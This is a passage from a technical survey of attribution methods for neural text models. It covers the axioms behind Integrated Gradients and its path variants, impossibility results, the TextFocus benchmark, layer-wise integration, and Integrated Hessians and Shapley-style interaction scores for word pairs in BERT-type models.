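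The claim about path methods fails because the proof doesn't carry over from cost sharing to neural networks. For example, a path for $x_1 x_2$ can go from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ by raising $x_1$ first, return along the route that raises $x_2$ first, and then repeat the first leg. The attributions are $(0,1) - (1,0) + (0,1) = (-1, 2)$. They sum to 1, and the method satisfies all four axioms, but $x_1$ gets a negative score although raising it never lowers the product. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule this out with non-decreasing positivity, an axiom under which no attribution may be negative if the output never falls along any monotone path, meaning one that moves each feature from baseline to input without backtracking. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with linearity, completeness and sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages over monotone paths, which include IG and the Shapley value.

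To get from there to IG alone takes further axioms, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four versions:

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline, on smooth models | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity |
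| All methods with a baseline, on smooth models | A fixed division of monomials, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance requires the attributions to stay the same when one feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This closes the gap in the symmetry argument because a change of units can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input into all ones, provided every feature differs between the two. All features then have matching values, and symmetry forces the path to be straight.

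Proportionality requires that when a model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, each input receives credit in proportion to its size. Under symmetric monotonicity, if one feature's derivative never exceeds another's between baseline and input, its attribution per unit of change must not exceed the other's either. The rule for monomials divides credit in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^2 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, IG gives ⅔ to $x_1$ and ⅓ to $x_2$, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each.

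The repaired theorems are sound, but how convincing they are depends on whether one accepts the additional axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find proportionality more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists. Affine scale invariance makes good sense for temperatures but is less compelling for the dimensions of a word embedding, which have no units and which nobody measures separately.

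### Keeping the path close to real words

The point halfway between the embedding of "good" and the padding embedding usually isn't the embedding of any word. The classifier wasn't trained on such points, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it classifies English text. Sanyal and Ren measure this problem with the word-approximation error, the average distance from the points on the path to the nearest word embedding in the vocabulary.

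Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG) instead builds a path out of points near real words. Starting from the word to be explained, the algorithm searches that word's nearest neighbours for an anchor, the next word on the way to the baseline. In some of its 768 dimensions, the anchor usually falls outside the range between the previous word and the baseline. The algorithm resets those dimensions to values slightly closer to the baseline than the previous word's, so that every dimension moves in only one direction. It then repeats the search from the anchor. The *greedy* version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest correction, and the other version picks the one with the most dimensions already in range.

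DIG is still a path method, so it satisfies completeness if the integral is exact. In practice it approximates the integral with a limited number of uneven steps, so completeness holds only approximately. It also loses affine scale invariance, because stretching one embedding dimension changes which words are nearest.

For DistilBERT on SST-2, DIG reduced the word-approximation error from 0.344 to 0.229. Sanyal and Ren tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on three sets of film reviews and report that DIG beat IG and the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. This looked like good evidence that IG's straight-line path was the problem.

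Enguehard then repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline, and the order reversed. IG had higher comprehensiveness than DIG in all nine combinations. The numbers for DistilBERT on SST-2 show how much the baseline matters:

| Method | Comprehensiveness, padding baseline (Sanyal and Ren) | Comprehensiveness, mask baseline (Enguehard) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.112 | 0.112 |
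| IG | 0.248 | 0.445 |
| DIG, greedy | 0.310 | 0.384 |

Gradient × Input uses no baseline and scored the same in both papers, which suggests that the test conditions matched. The BERT results aren't comparable, because there it scored 0.168 in one paper and 0.092 in the other. Changing the baseline improved IG by 0.197, about three times as much as changing the path had. Enguehard also found that DIG doesn't need its rule that every dimension must move in one direction. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) still aims to stay near words. It proposes another curved path and reports better results than existing methods on almost all metrics for sentiment and question answering.

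### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard criticizes the straight line for a different reason. It moves all words at once, so the points in between can represent sentences with no meaning or a different one. For each word $i$, Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG) therefore moves only that word from the mask token to its real embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence intact. The baseline $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is the original sentence with word $i$ masked.

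SIG had higher comprehensiveness than IG in seven of the nine combinations. On BERT and SST-2, for example, it scored 0.392 and IG 0.345. In exchange, the scores no longer sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. Completeness holds only within each word:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i}).$$

The right-hand side of this equation is the drop in output when one masks word $i$, which is the leave-one-out score. SIG then divides all the word scores by a common norm, which doesn't change their order. Anyone who wants only one score per word can therefore skip the integral and run the model once on the full sentence and once with each word masked, though Enguehard doesn't draw this consequence. The gradients add information only about individual embedding dimensions, and the user loses this information when summing over them.

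It also makes SIG's success less surprising. Comprehensiveness measures how the output changes after removing the top 20% of words, and SIG ranks words by how the output changes after removing each one alone. The sum of SIG's scores differs greatly from the total change in output, by 4.82 on average for BERT, because the effects of some words overlap or depend on each other.

### The path of least resistance

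Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, choose the path according to the model instead of the vocabulary. They worry that a straight line may run for a long way through a region of steep gradients, such as the boundary between two classes, and so pick up large attributions that cancel each other out. Their Geodesic IG looks for the path with the smallest value of

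$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \big|\nabla F(\gamma(t)) \cdot \dot\gamma(t)\big|\, dt,$$

which is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along the way. For simple problems they find it with a shortest-path search over sampled points. For images they start from the straight line and adjust it by optimisation, which only approximates the shortest path.

More than one path often satisfies the definition. $L$ can't be smaller than the net change in output, and it equals the net change on every path where the output only rises or only falls. In the attention step calculated earlier, the output rises along the whole straight line, so ordinary IG already follows a path of least resistance there.

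Salek and Enguehard support the method with a new axiom, no-cancellation completeness, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to sum to the absolute change in output. They state a theorem that a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is a geodesic, meaning a shortest path in this sense. The theorem is false as stated. For $F = x_1 - x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, every path gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their absolute values sum to 3, but the output changes by 1.

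The axiom would be a poor fit for sentiment anyway, because a review that praises the acting and complains about the plot contains both positive and negative evidence, and an attribution without cancellation couldn't show both.

The experiments support Geodesic IG better than the theory does. On 100 photographs, it scored 0.27 for comprehensiveness, averaged over many deletion levels, against 0.21 for IG, but it took several hundred times as long. Salek and Enguehard haven't tested it on text.

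### What complete attributions cannot tell

All of these variants change the path or the baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to any path, as long as the method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

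They consider a user who wants to know how the output would respond to a small change in one feature. Completeness gets in the way of this even with a single feature. Compare

$$F(x) = x \quad\text{and}\quad G(x) = \min(3x,\; 2 - x)$$

at the input $x = 1$ with the baseline 0. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so every complete method gives $x$ an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in $x$ raises $F$ and lowers $G$. The attribution can't distinguish them, while the plain gradient does so at once.

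The theorem generalises this under two assumptions. First, the feature's baseline value must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. Second, for any behaviour inside the neighbourhood, the class of possible models must contain those that behave this way there and continue outside it as simple piecewise-linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. GELU networks such as BERT can only approximate the kinks, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but smoothing the kink in $G$ wouldn't help the user.

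Now let the user choose between two hypotheses about the local behaviour, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ and $\mathcal{F}_1$ be the models that fit each one, and let $h$ be any rule that turns the attributions $\Phi(f)$ into a probability of choosing the second. Then

$$\inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f)) \;\le\; \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} h(\Phi(f)).$$

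The guaranteed rate of correct detections never exceeds the worst-case rate of false alarms, so the guarantee is no better than a coin flip's. The proof works like the example with $F$ and $G$. Whatever the model does near the input, changing its behavior between there and the baseline can give the attribution any desired value.

A worst case over all possible models might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examine specific models. For a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets and tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. IG and SHAP, a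 method based on the Shapley value, came close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but were no better than chance on images.

None of these experiments used text. With text, people usually want to know what would happen if a word were missing or different, and rarely ask about small changes to an embedding. The theorem doesn't cover the comparison with the baseline itself. If every word is replaced by the baseline at once, completeness gives the exact change in the model's output, but it gives no such guarantee for a single word, because words interact. Bilodeau and colleagues' practical advice also applies to text. They recommend deciding on the question first and, if possible, answering it directly by running the model on changed inputs.

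*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here describes the ranking, not the sum of the attributions.

### Finding the right sentence: TextFocus

Mariotti and colleagues test whether an attribution method can find the part of a text that contains the evidence, which is an easier question than the one Bilodeau and colleagues ask. They build a mosaic of sentences, half from a target class and half from other classes, in random order with separators between them. Attributions for the target class should be positive in its own sentences and negative in the others. The TextFocus score is the share of total absolute attribution that has the correct sign, after adjusting for sentence length. Random attributions score about 0.5.

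The mosaics contained only sentences that the model classified correctly on their own. Mariotti and colleagues used three existing fine-tuned DistilBERT classifiers, for SST-2, longer IMDB film reviews, and tweets labelled with six emotions. Each mosaic had four sentences, or two reviews for IMDB because input length is limited.

| Method | SST-2 (1,746 mosaics) | IMDB (7,014 mosaics) | Emotion (1,202 mosaics) |
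|---|---|---|---|
| IG, unknown-word baseline | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

LIME deletes random words many times and fits a linear model to the results. It was slightly better than IG on IMDB, but its scores vary from run to run. Mariotti and colleagues rank IG first overall. They also checked that the score depends on what the model has learned. With a randomly initialised network, IG's average on SST-2 fell to 0.51.

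Gradient × Input amounts to one-step IG. Its failure is consistent with its low comprehensiveness in Enguehard's tests. Averaging gradients along the path makes a large difference on these models.

However, TextFocus is a coarse test. A method that spread its attribution evenly over every word of the correct sentence would get a perfect score without showing which words mattered. The classifiers were also trained on single texts, not on several joined together. A mostly positive review may contain real criticism that the score counts as an error. The six methods didn't include LRP, so the ranking doesn't help in choosing between IG and LRP. *AttnLRP* compares the two directly on larger models.

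The TextFocus results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because IG can locate evidence for a class in the right sentence even when a word's attribution doesn't predict how the output would respond to a small change. IG has also helped find faults in text models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs, and found that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

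### Integrating at every layer

Ordinary IG attributes the output directly to the embeddings, so it doesn't show where in the network a word became important. Two methods from 2026 apply it layer by layer, but they integrate different quantities.

Mersha and Kalita's Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (CA-LIG) attributes the class score to the hidden-state vectors that enter each Transformer block, interpolating them between a baseline and their actual values. The attributions at layer $l$ sum to the class score minus the score that the network would produce from that layer's baseline. If each layer has its own zero baseline, these totals can differ between layers, because the network doesn't turn zero embeddings into zero hidden states.

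CA-LIG then rescales the token scores, multiplies them by the gradients of the class score with respect to the attention weights, averages over heads, and multiplies the resulting matrices across all layers. The final map no longer adds up to a change in the class score, and Mersha and Kalita claim only "approximate conservation" for it. A coefficient $\lambda$ is meant to balance attention gradients against token scores, but they set it to 1 in all their experiments, which removes the separate term for the token scores from the formula.

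On film reviews in which people had marked the decisive passages, CA-LIG agreed with the human marks better than IG, LRP and attention-based methods. This agreement measures how plausible an explanation looks rather than how faithful it is to the model, for which the image results are more direct evidence. Adding the top-ranked patches to a blurred image gave an area under the confidence curve of 0.617 for CA-LIG and 0.473 for IG, where higher is better. Deleting the top-ranked patches gave 0.215 for CA-LIG and 0.346 for IG, where lower is better. An LRP variant that also uses attention gradients came much closer to CA-LIG, with 0.567 for insertion and 0.237 for deletion, so much of the advantage over IG may come from the attention gradients rather than from integrating at every layer.

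Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, leave the class score out altogether. Their Layer-wise Integrated Gradients measures how much each token contributes to another token's vector within one layer. IG needs a single number as its output, so they use the distance that the vector moves,

$$\mathcal{A}_j(a) = \lVert u_j(a) - u_j(0) \rVert_2,$$

where $u_j(a)$ is the attention output for token $j$ at the fraction $a$ of the path. By completeness, the contributions of all tokens sum to the full distance, and dividing by it turns them into shares that sum to 1. Suzuki and colleagues do the same for the feed-forward part and multiply the two sets of shares, adding up over the attention heads. The products again sum to 1, but they would do so even if the division among the tokens were wrong.

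The combined shares therefore need to be compared with those from applying IG to the whole layer at once. On 1,700 sentences with BERT-base, the mean distance between the two was smallest, at 0.214, when both calculations started with every token replaced by a copy of the target token. This baseline sets the target token's own contribution to zero in both calculations, which probably explains part of the agreement. With a zero baseline for the whole layer, the smallest mean distance was 0.769, though Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances across different reference baselines. Changing the attention baseline affected the distance much more than changing the feed-forward baseline, which made almost no difference.

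In one example sentence about a firm's falling profits, neighbouring words contributed most in the early layers, related phrases further away contributed more around layer 4, and contributions were almost even by the last layers. These contributions describe how information mixes inside BERT, but a token can contribute heavily in every layer and still not affect the predicted class if the classifier doesn't use the part of the vector that the token changed.

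## Integrated Hessians on DistilBERT: how pairs of words interact

IG and its variants give every word one score. In "not bad", the effect of each word depends on the other, so the score for "bad" mixes what the word contributes by itself with what it contributes through its interaction with "not". Janizek and colleagues developed IH to separate the two and tried it on DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. The attention step calculated earlier was simple enough that its IG formula could be differentiated by hand. For a real network, IH has to be written in terms of second derivatives.

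### Applying Integrated Gradients to its own output

Let $\phi_i(x)$ be the IG attribution of feature $i$ at the input $x$, and let $\Delta_i = x_i - x'_i$. If the network is smooth, $\phi_i$ is itself a smooth function of the input, so it has IG attributions of its own. IH defines the score of the pair $(i, j)$ as the attribution of $\phi_i$ to feature $j$:

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \Delta_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \phi_i\big(x' + \beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\beta, \qquad \phi_i(x) = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

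Take two different features first. Differentiating $\phi_i$ with respect to $x_j$ brings out a factor of $\alpha$, because $x_j$ enters $F$ only as $\alpha x_j$:

$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_j} = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \alpha\, \frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha.$$

The outer integral evaluates this at the fraction $\beta$ of the path. There $\Delta_i$ shrinks to $\beta\Delta_i$, and a point at the fraction $\alpha$ of the shortened path lies at $\alpha\beta$ of the full one. The off-diagonal formula is therefore

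$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \Delta_i \Delta_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta.$$

On the diagonal, $x_i$ also appears in the factor in front of the integral, so the product rule adds a term with the first derivative:

$$\Gamma_{ii}(x) = \Delta_i \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha\, d\beta + \Delta_i^2 \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i^2}\, d\alpha\, d\beta.$$

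The two path variables occur only as the product $u = \alpha\beta$, so the double integral reduces to a single integral along the same straight line that IG uses. In the off-diagonal formula, the second derivative at the point $u$ has weight $-u \ln u$. This weight is zero at both ends of the path and largest about 37% of the way from the baseline. About 60% of it falls in the first half of the path, where a text model's inputs are closer to the baseline than to the real word embeddings. Doubts about whether a network behaves sensibly at such points therefore apply to IH at least as much as to IG.

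### Row sums and the other axioms

IG is complete for every smooth function, including $\phi_i$. Applying completeness to $\phi_i$ gives

$$\sum_j \Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x') = \phi_i(x),$$

because the factor $\Delta_i$ makes $\phi_i$ zero at the baseline. Each row therefore sums to the feature's IG attribution. Adding up the rows and using completeness once more, this time for $F$, gives

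$$\sum_i \sum_j \Gamma_{ij}(x) = \sum_i \phi_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Rearranging the row sum gives the main effect, $\Gamma_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Gamma_{ij}$. If a feature interacts with no other, its main effect equals its IG attribution.

The other axioms carry over because IH is IG used twice. Implementation invariance and linearity hold for the matrix just as they do for single scores, while sensitivity and symmetry take a new form:

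- Sensitivity: if only features $i$ and $j$ differ from the baseline, then $\Gamma_{ii} + \Gamma_{jj} + 2\Gamma_{ij} = F(x) - F(x')$, and every other entry is zero.
- Symmetry: $\Gamma_{ij} = \Gamma_{ji}$ if the second derivatives are continuous. Interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines also have the same interaction with any third feature.

Implementation invariance rules out some rival methods. Neural Interaction Detection, for example, finds interactions from the weights of a network's first layer, which can be very different in two networks that compute the same function.

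### XOR and saturation

Janizek and colleagues illustrate the gain over IG with a network that computes XOR, a function that is high when exactly one of two binary features is on. The polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ has the same values at the four corners and is easier to work with. With the baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives both features zero at the input $(0,0)$, since nothing has changed. At $(1,1)$, each feature gets 1 from its linear term and −1 from its half of the product, which again makes zero. IG can't distinguish an input with no features from one where two features cancel each other out. IH gives only zeros at $(0,0)$, but at $(1,1)$ it gives

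$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian at the input would also reveal the interaction in this polynomial, because the mixed second derivative is −2 everywhere. But the trained XOR network is flat around all four corners, so its second derivatives there are almost zero.

In a two-feature version of the saturating curve from the first section, $F = 1 - e^{-5(x_1 + x_2)}$, either feature alone raises the output from 0 to 0.993, and both together raise it to 1.000. The second feature adds almost nothing, so the joint effect is −0.987. But the mixed second derivative at $(1,1)$ is only −0.001, because the curve is nearly flat there. IH also covers the earlier part of the path, where the curve bends, and gives two interaction entries of −0.470 and two main effects of 0.970.

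### ReLU networks and SoftPlus

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 if either feature is missing, so its whole effect is an interaction. But its graph consists of two flat pieces that meet at a kink. The second derivatives are zero on both pieces and don't exist at the kink, so the off-diagonal formula gives an interaction of zero. The same happens in any network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU.

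The definition of IH still works here. On the upper piece, $\phi_1 = x_1\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{x_1 + x_2}\big)$, which depends on $x_2$, and applying IG to it gives $\Gamma_{12} = \tfrac14 \ln 2 = 0.173$. The error comes from moving the derivative inside the integral, which requires continuous derivatives.

Janizek and colleagues therefore replace every ReLU in the trained network with

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big),$$

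which rounds off the kink. (They print the exponent with a minus sign, which would give the mirror image.) With a large $\beta$, the formula recovers the 0.173. No retraining is necessary, and they cite a proof that the replacement barely changes a network's outputs and first-order attributions. A smaller $\beta$ gives a smoother function that needs fewer integration points. They confirmed this on randomly initialised networks with five and ten hidden layers, and the deeper network benefited more. However, a smaller $\beta$ also moves the function further away from the network that the user wants to explain.

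*SmoothHess* (2023) leaves the network unchanged. It averages the output over a Gaussian neighbourhood of the input and estimates the second derivatives of that average from ordinary gradients.

BERT-type models need neither remedy, because GELU and softmax are already smooth.

### Word pairs in film reviews

Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT for three epochs on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The model reached 0.907 accuracy on the validation set, compared with 0.82 for a convolutional network trained from scratch. They used the embedding of the padding token as the baseline for integration, with 256 integration points.

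IH first scores pairs of embedding dimensions. Summing the 768 × 768 scores for two words gives one score per word pair, and each row still sums to that word's IG attribution. The diagonal then also includes interactions among a word's own dimensions, so a word's main effect excludes only its interactions with other words.

DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and IH gave "not" and "bad" a positive interaction. The convolutional network classified the same sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence. Its interactions were mostly negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". In another sentence, "painfully" had a negative attribution but a large positive interaction with "funny". The interactions between "nonprofessional" and the surrounding words outweighed its negative main effect.

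The least intuitive example is a series that runs from "a bad movie" to "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Each adjective interacts negatively with "movie", but the adjectives interact positively with one another. Saturation explains this, as in the exponential curve with its sign reversed. Once "bad" has made the output strongly negative, "terrible" can't lower it much further, so the two words together lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects. DistilBERT's confidence in the negative class rose only from 0.9981 to 0.9984 over the series. The final softmax can't be the only cause, because the log-odds also hardly moved, from about 6.3 to 6.4.

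Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, counter that a pair such as "bad" and "awful" should get a negative score. Their method, ArchAttribute, keeps the pair, sets every other word to the baseline and measures how much the output changes. For the reversed exponential curve it would give −1.000, which is the pair's total effect, whereas the joint effect is +0.987, which is that total minus the sum of the two separate effects.

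Using a BERT model, Tsang and colleagues also compared several methods' scores with people's sentiment ratings of phrases. The correlation was 0.836 for ArchAttribute, 0.737 for IG and 0.128 for IH. The test is unfair to IH because the sentiment of a phrase includes the main effects that an interaction score leaves out. Still, the result shows that a positive interaction doesn't necessarily indicate positive sentiment.

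Some of the interactions in DistilBERT make no obvious sense. The words in "a good" interacted negatively in one review, and those in "this english" interacted positively in another. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the training data may be too limited or that effects among three or more words may play a role. All these sentences are illustrations, and the study does not measure how often IH is right about DistilBERT.

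### Tests on simulated data

The quantitative evidence comes from small networks and artificial data with known interactions. Janizek and colleagues drew ten independent features from a normal distribution and defined the label as a randomly weighted sum of 20 of the 45 possible pairwise terms. A three-layer ReLU network with 64 units per layer learned this label almost perfectly.

They then adapted ROAR, the deletion test that retrains the model. Deleting two features would remove their main effects along with their interaction, so they changed the label instead. They took the term that a method ranked highest, multiplied it by random noise, retrained the network five times and measured the error, then did the same for the next term. A better ranking makes the error rise faster. They repeated the test with five kinds of terms: $\tanh(x_i + x_j)$, $\cos(x_i + x_j)$, products, maxima and minima.

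According to the main text, IH beat every existing method on all five. According to the appendix, it only matched a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which takes far more computing time. The tie is the safer reading because the caption under the main result also names this index as an exception.

A second test used five features and all ten pairs. Averaged over the whole dataset, IH, the Shapley interaction index and the plain Hessian all put the ten pairs in exactly the right order. For individual inputs, the rank correlations with the true terms were very different:

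| Method | Products | Minima and maxima |
|---|---|---|
| IH | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the input | 0.008 | −0.086 |
| Contextual Decomposition | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Contextual Decomposition splits each layer's output into the part due to chosen features and the rest. The second derivative of a product is constant, so the Hessian ranks the pairs in the same order for every input unless one multiplies it by the feature values. This, rather than saturation, is probably why the Hessian fails on products.

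Even the best methods did poorly on minima and maxima, perhaps partly because the "true interaction" they had to match includes main effects that a good interaction score should leave out. These main effects arise because $\max(x_1, x_2)$ can change when only one feature moves.

The only check against outside evidence used a feed-forward network that predicted how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. IH assigned a strong negative interaction to venetoclax and artemisinin. Janizek and colleagues then used measurements of the single drugs, which had never been given to the network, to identify the samples in which the two drugs reinforced each other. The IH values were higher in those samples ($p \approx 0.0002$).

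### How to divide a joint effect

The Shapley interaction index comes from game theory. It switches features between their actual values and the baseline and never evaluates the points in between. If $F(S)$ is the output with the features in $S$ at their actual values and all others at the baseline, the index for a pair among $n$ features is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 2)!}{(n-1)!} \Big[F(S \cup \{i,j\}) - F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S \cup \{j\}) + F(S)\Big],$$

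where $S$ runs over all sets of the remaining features. The bracket is the joint effect of $i$ and $j$ when the features in $S$ are present, and the index averages it. An exact calculation needs an output for every subset of features, so their number doubles with each additional word.

For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the index gives the pair a score of 1, which is the full joint effect. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that for single features the index equals the Shapley value. Each feature here therefore gets another ½, and the scores sum to 2 although the output rises by only 1. In *Faith-Shap* (2022), the axioms that uniquely determine the index include recursive ones, which tie the scores of larger groups to those of smaller groups, but not completeness. Janizek and colleagues consider the choice between the two subjective. *The Shapley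 Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) restores completeness by crediting a single feature only with the change it causes alone.

IH is complete, but half of $x_1x_2$ ends up in the main effects, as shown earlier. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, explain why. With a zero baseline, IG's rule for monomials gives feature $i$ of $x^m = x_1^{m_1} x_2^{m_2} \cdots$ the share $m_i / \lVert m \rVert_1$, where $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the exponents. That attribution is the same monomial times a constant, so the second use of IG just multiplies by another share:

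$$\Gamma_{ij}(x^m) = \frac{m_i\, m_j}{\lVert m \rVert_1^2}\, x^m.$$

The formula accounts for the four entries of ¼ that $x_1x_2$ produced earlier. For models that equal their Taylor series, it determines IH completely.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose that an effect which disappears whenever either of two features is at its baseline should belong to the pair alone. They call it the pair's synergy and prove that every function splits into such synergies in exactly one way. IH breaks their rule, and they offer two repairs. Augmented IH gives single features and pairs their synergies directly and applies IH only to effects of three or more features. Sum of Powers divides those larger effects among pairs and gives single features nothing from them. The scores below are for inputs of 1, and the pair scores combine both off-diagonal entries:

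| Method | $x_1x_2$: each feature | $x_1x_2$: pair | $x_1^2x_2x_3$: features 1, 2, 3 | $x_1^2x_2x_3$: pairs 12, 13, 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IH | ¼ | ½ | ¼, 1/16, 1/16 | ¼, ¼, ⅛ |
| Augmented IH | 0 | 1 | ¼, 1/16, 1/16 | ¼, ¼, ⅛ |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | ⅜, ⅜, ¼ |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Shapley interaction index | ½ | 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½, ½, ½ |

Augmented IH and Sum of Powers share a practical drawback for text. The synergy of two words depends on the model's outputs for sentences in which every other word is a padding or mask token, and classifiers are rarely trained on such sentences.

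Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, avoid the leak into the main effects by keeping feature $i$ at its actual value. They switch the other features on in every possible order and average the resulting changes in the attribution of $i$. In the attention step from earlier, the value alone has an IG attribution of 2, and switching on the attention score adds 0.524. The attention score alone has an attribution of 0, and switching on the value adds 0.476. The main effects are therefore 2 and 0, which match what each feature does alone, while IH gave 2.268 and 0.221. The interaction scores are also directional, since the influence of $a$ on $v$ can differ from that of $v$ on $a$. Adding the scores for the two directions gives Sum of Powers.

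Baniecki and colleagues show the same leak in a small Transformer that adds integers. IH found the interaction between a minus sign and the 5 after it, but it also gave the minus sign a main effect, although a minus sign alone gives no information about the sum. Their procedure can start from any first-order method, including AttnLRP.

### Baselines and later tests on language

If feature $i$ has its baseline value, $\Delta_i$ is zero and so are all its interactions. For example, the IH interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $x_1x_2$ is zero at $(1,1)$ when the baseline is $(1, 0)$. Janizek and colleagues offer a version called Expected Hessians that averages over many baselines from the training data, but they used a single baseline for DistilBERT.

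Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, measured how much the baseline matters. They trained small networks to recognise artificial languages with 100% accuracy, which is hardly possible without learning the rule. They then ranked each symbol's interactions with all the others and recorded the position of the correct partner. A score of 1 means the correct partner always came first, and random rankings score about 0.5. The published figures are for LSTMs, an older, recurrent type of network, but Transformers gave similar results.

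In the simplest language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical. IH scored 0.81 with a zero baseline, 1.00 when averaged over valid strings as baselines, and 0.31 with invalid strings. In a language of nested brackets, IH scored 0.591 with a zero baseline and 0.837 when the baseline swapped round and square brackets. With the same swapped baseline, the Shapley interaction index scored a perfect 1.000.

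They then tested RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, on judging whether sentences are grammatical. Here a word's correct partner was the word it depends on in the syntax tree.

| Method | Zero baseline | Padding baseline |
|---|---|---|
| IH | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Removing both words | 0.702 | 0.757 |

IH was barely better than chance with the padding baseline, the kind Janizek and colleagues used for DistilBERT. RoBERTa needn't rely on syntax trees, and Jumelet and Zuidema warn against strong claims about faithfulness here. But the other methods found much more of that structure in the same model. The tie between IH and the Shapley interaction index on simulated data therefore doesn't seem to carry over to language.

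Methods can even disagree about the sign of an interaction. In *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (2023), a BERT model classified "you might not buy the ideas" as negative. The Shapley interaction index gave "not" and "buy" a negative interaction, while the paper's new asymmetric index gave them a positive one. An example like this can't show which index is better, because the right answer isn't known.

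The calculation is simpler for Sentence Transformers that compare two texts. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, score every pair of tokens, one from each text. Because the model encodes each text separately, the scores require only first derivatives, integrated along one path per text. They found that a few token pairs sometimes dominated the predicted similarity.

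Finally, IH describes pairs only. At $(1,1,1)$, it gives $x_1x_2x_3$ a matrix in which all nine entries are 1/9. The function

$$\tfrac49(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3) - \tfrac19(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$$

has exactly the same matrix, although it contains no effect of three features together. In a phrase such as "not very bad", where the meaning depends on all three words, IH has to spread the joint effect over pairs and single words. A third application of IG would distinguish the two functions. Janizek and colleagues mention that one could continue in this way, but they didn't try it.

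## Why conservation fails in BERT, and the repair that freezes attention weights

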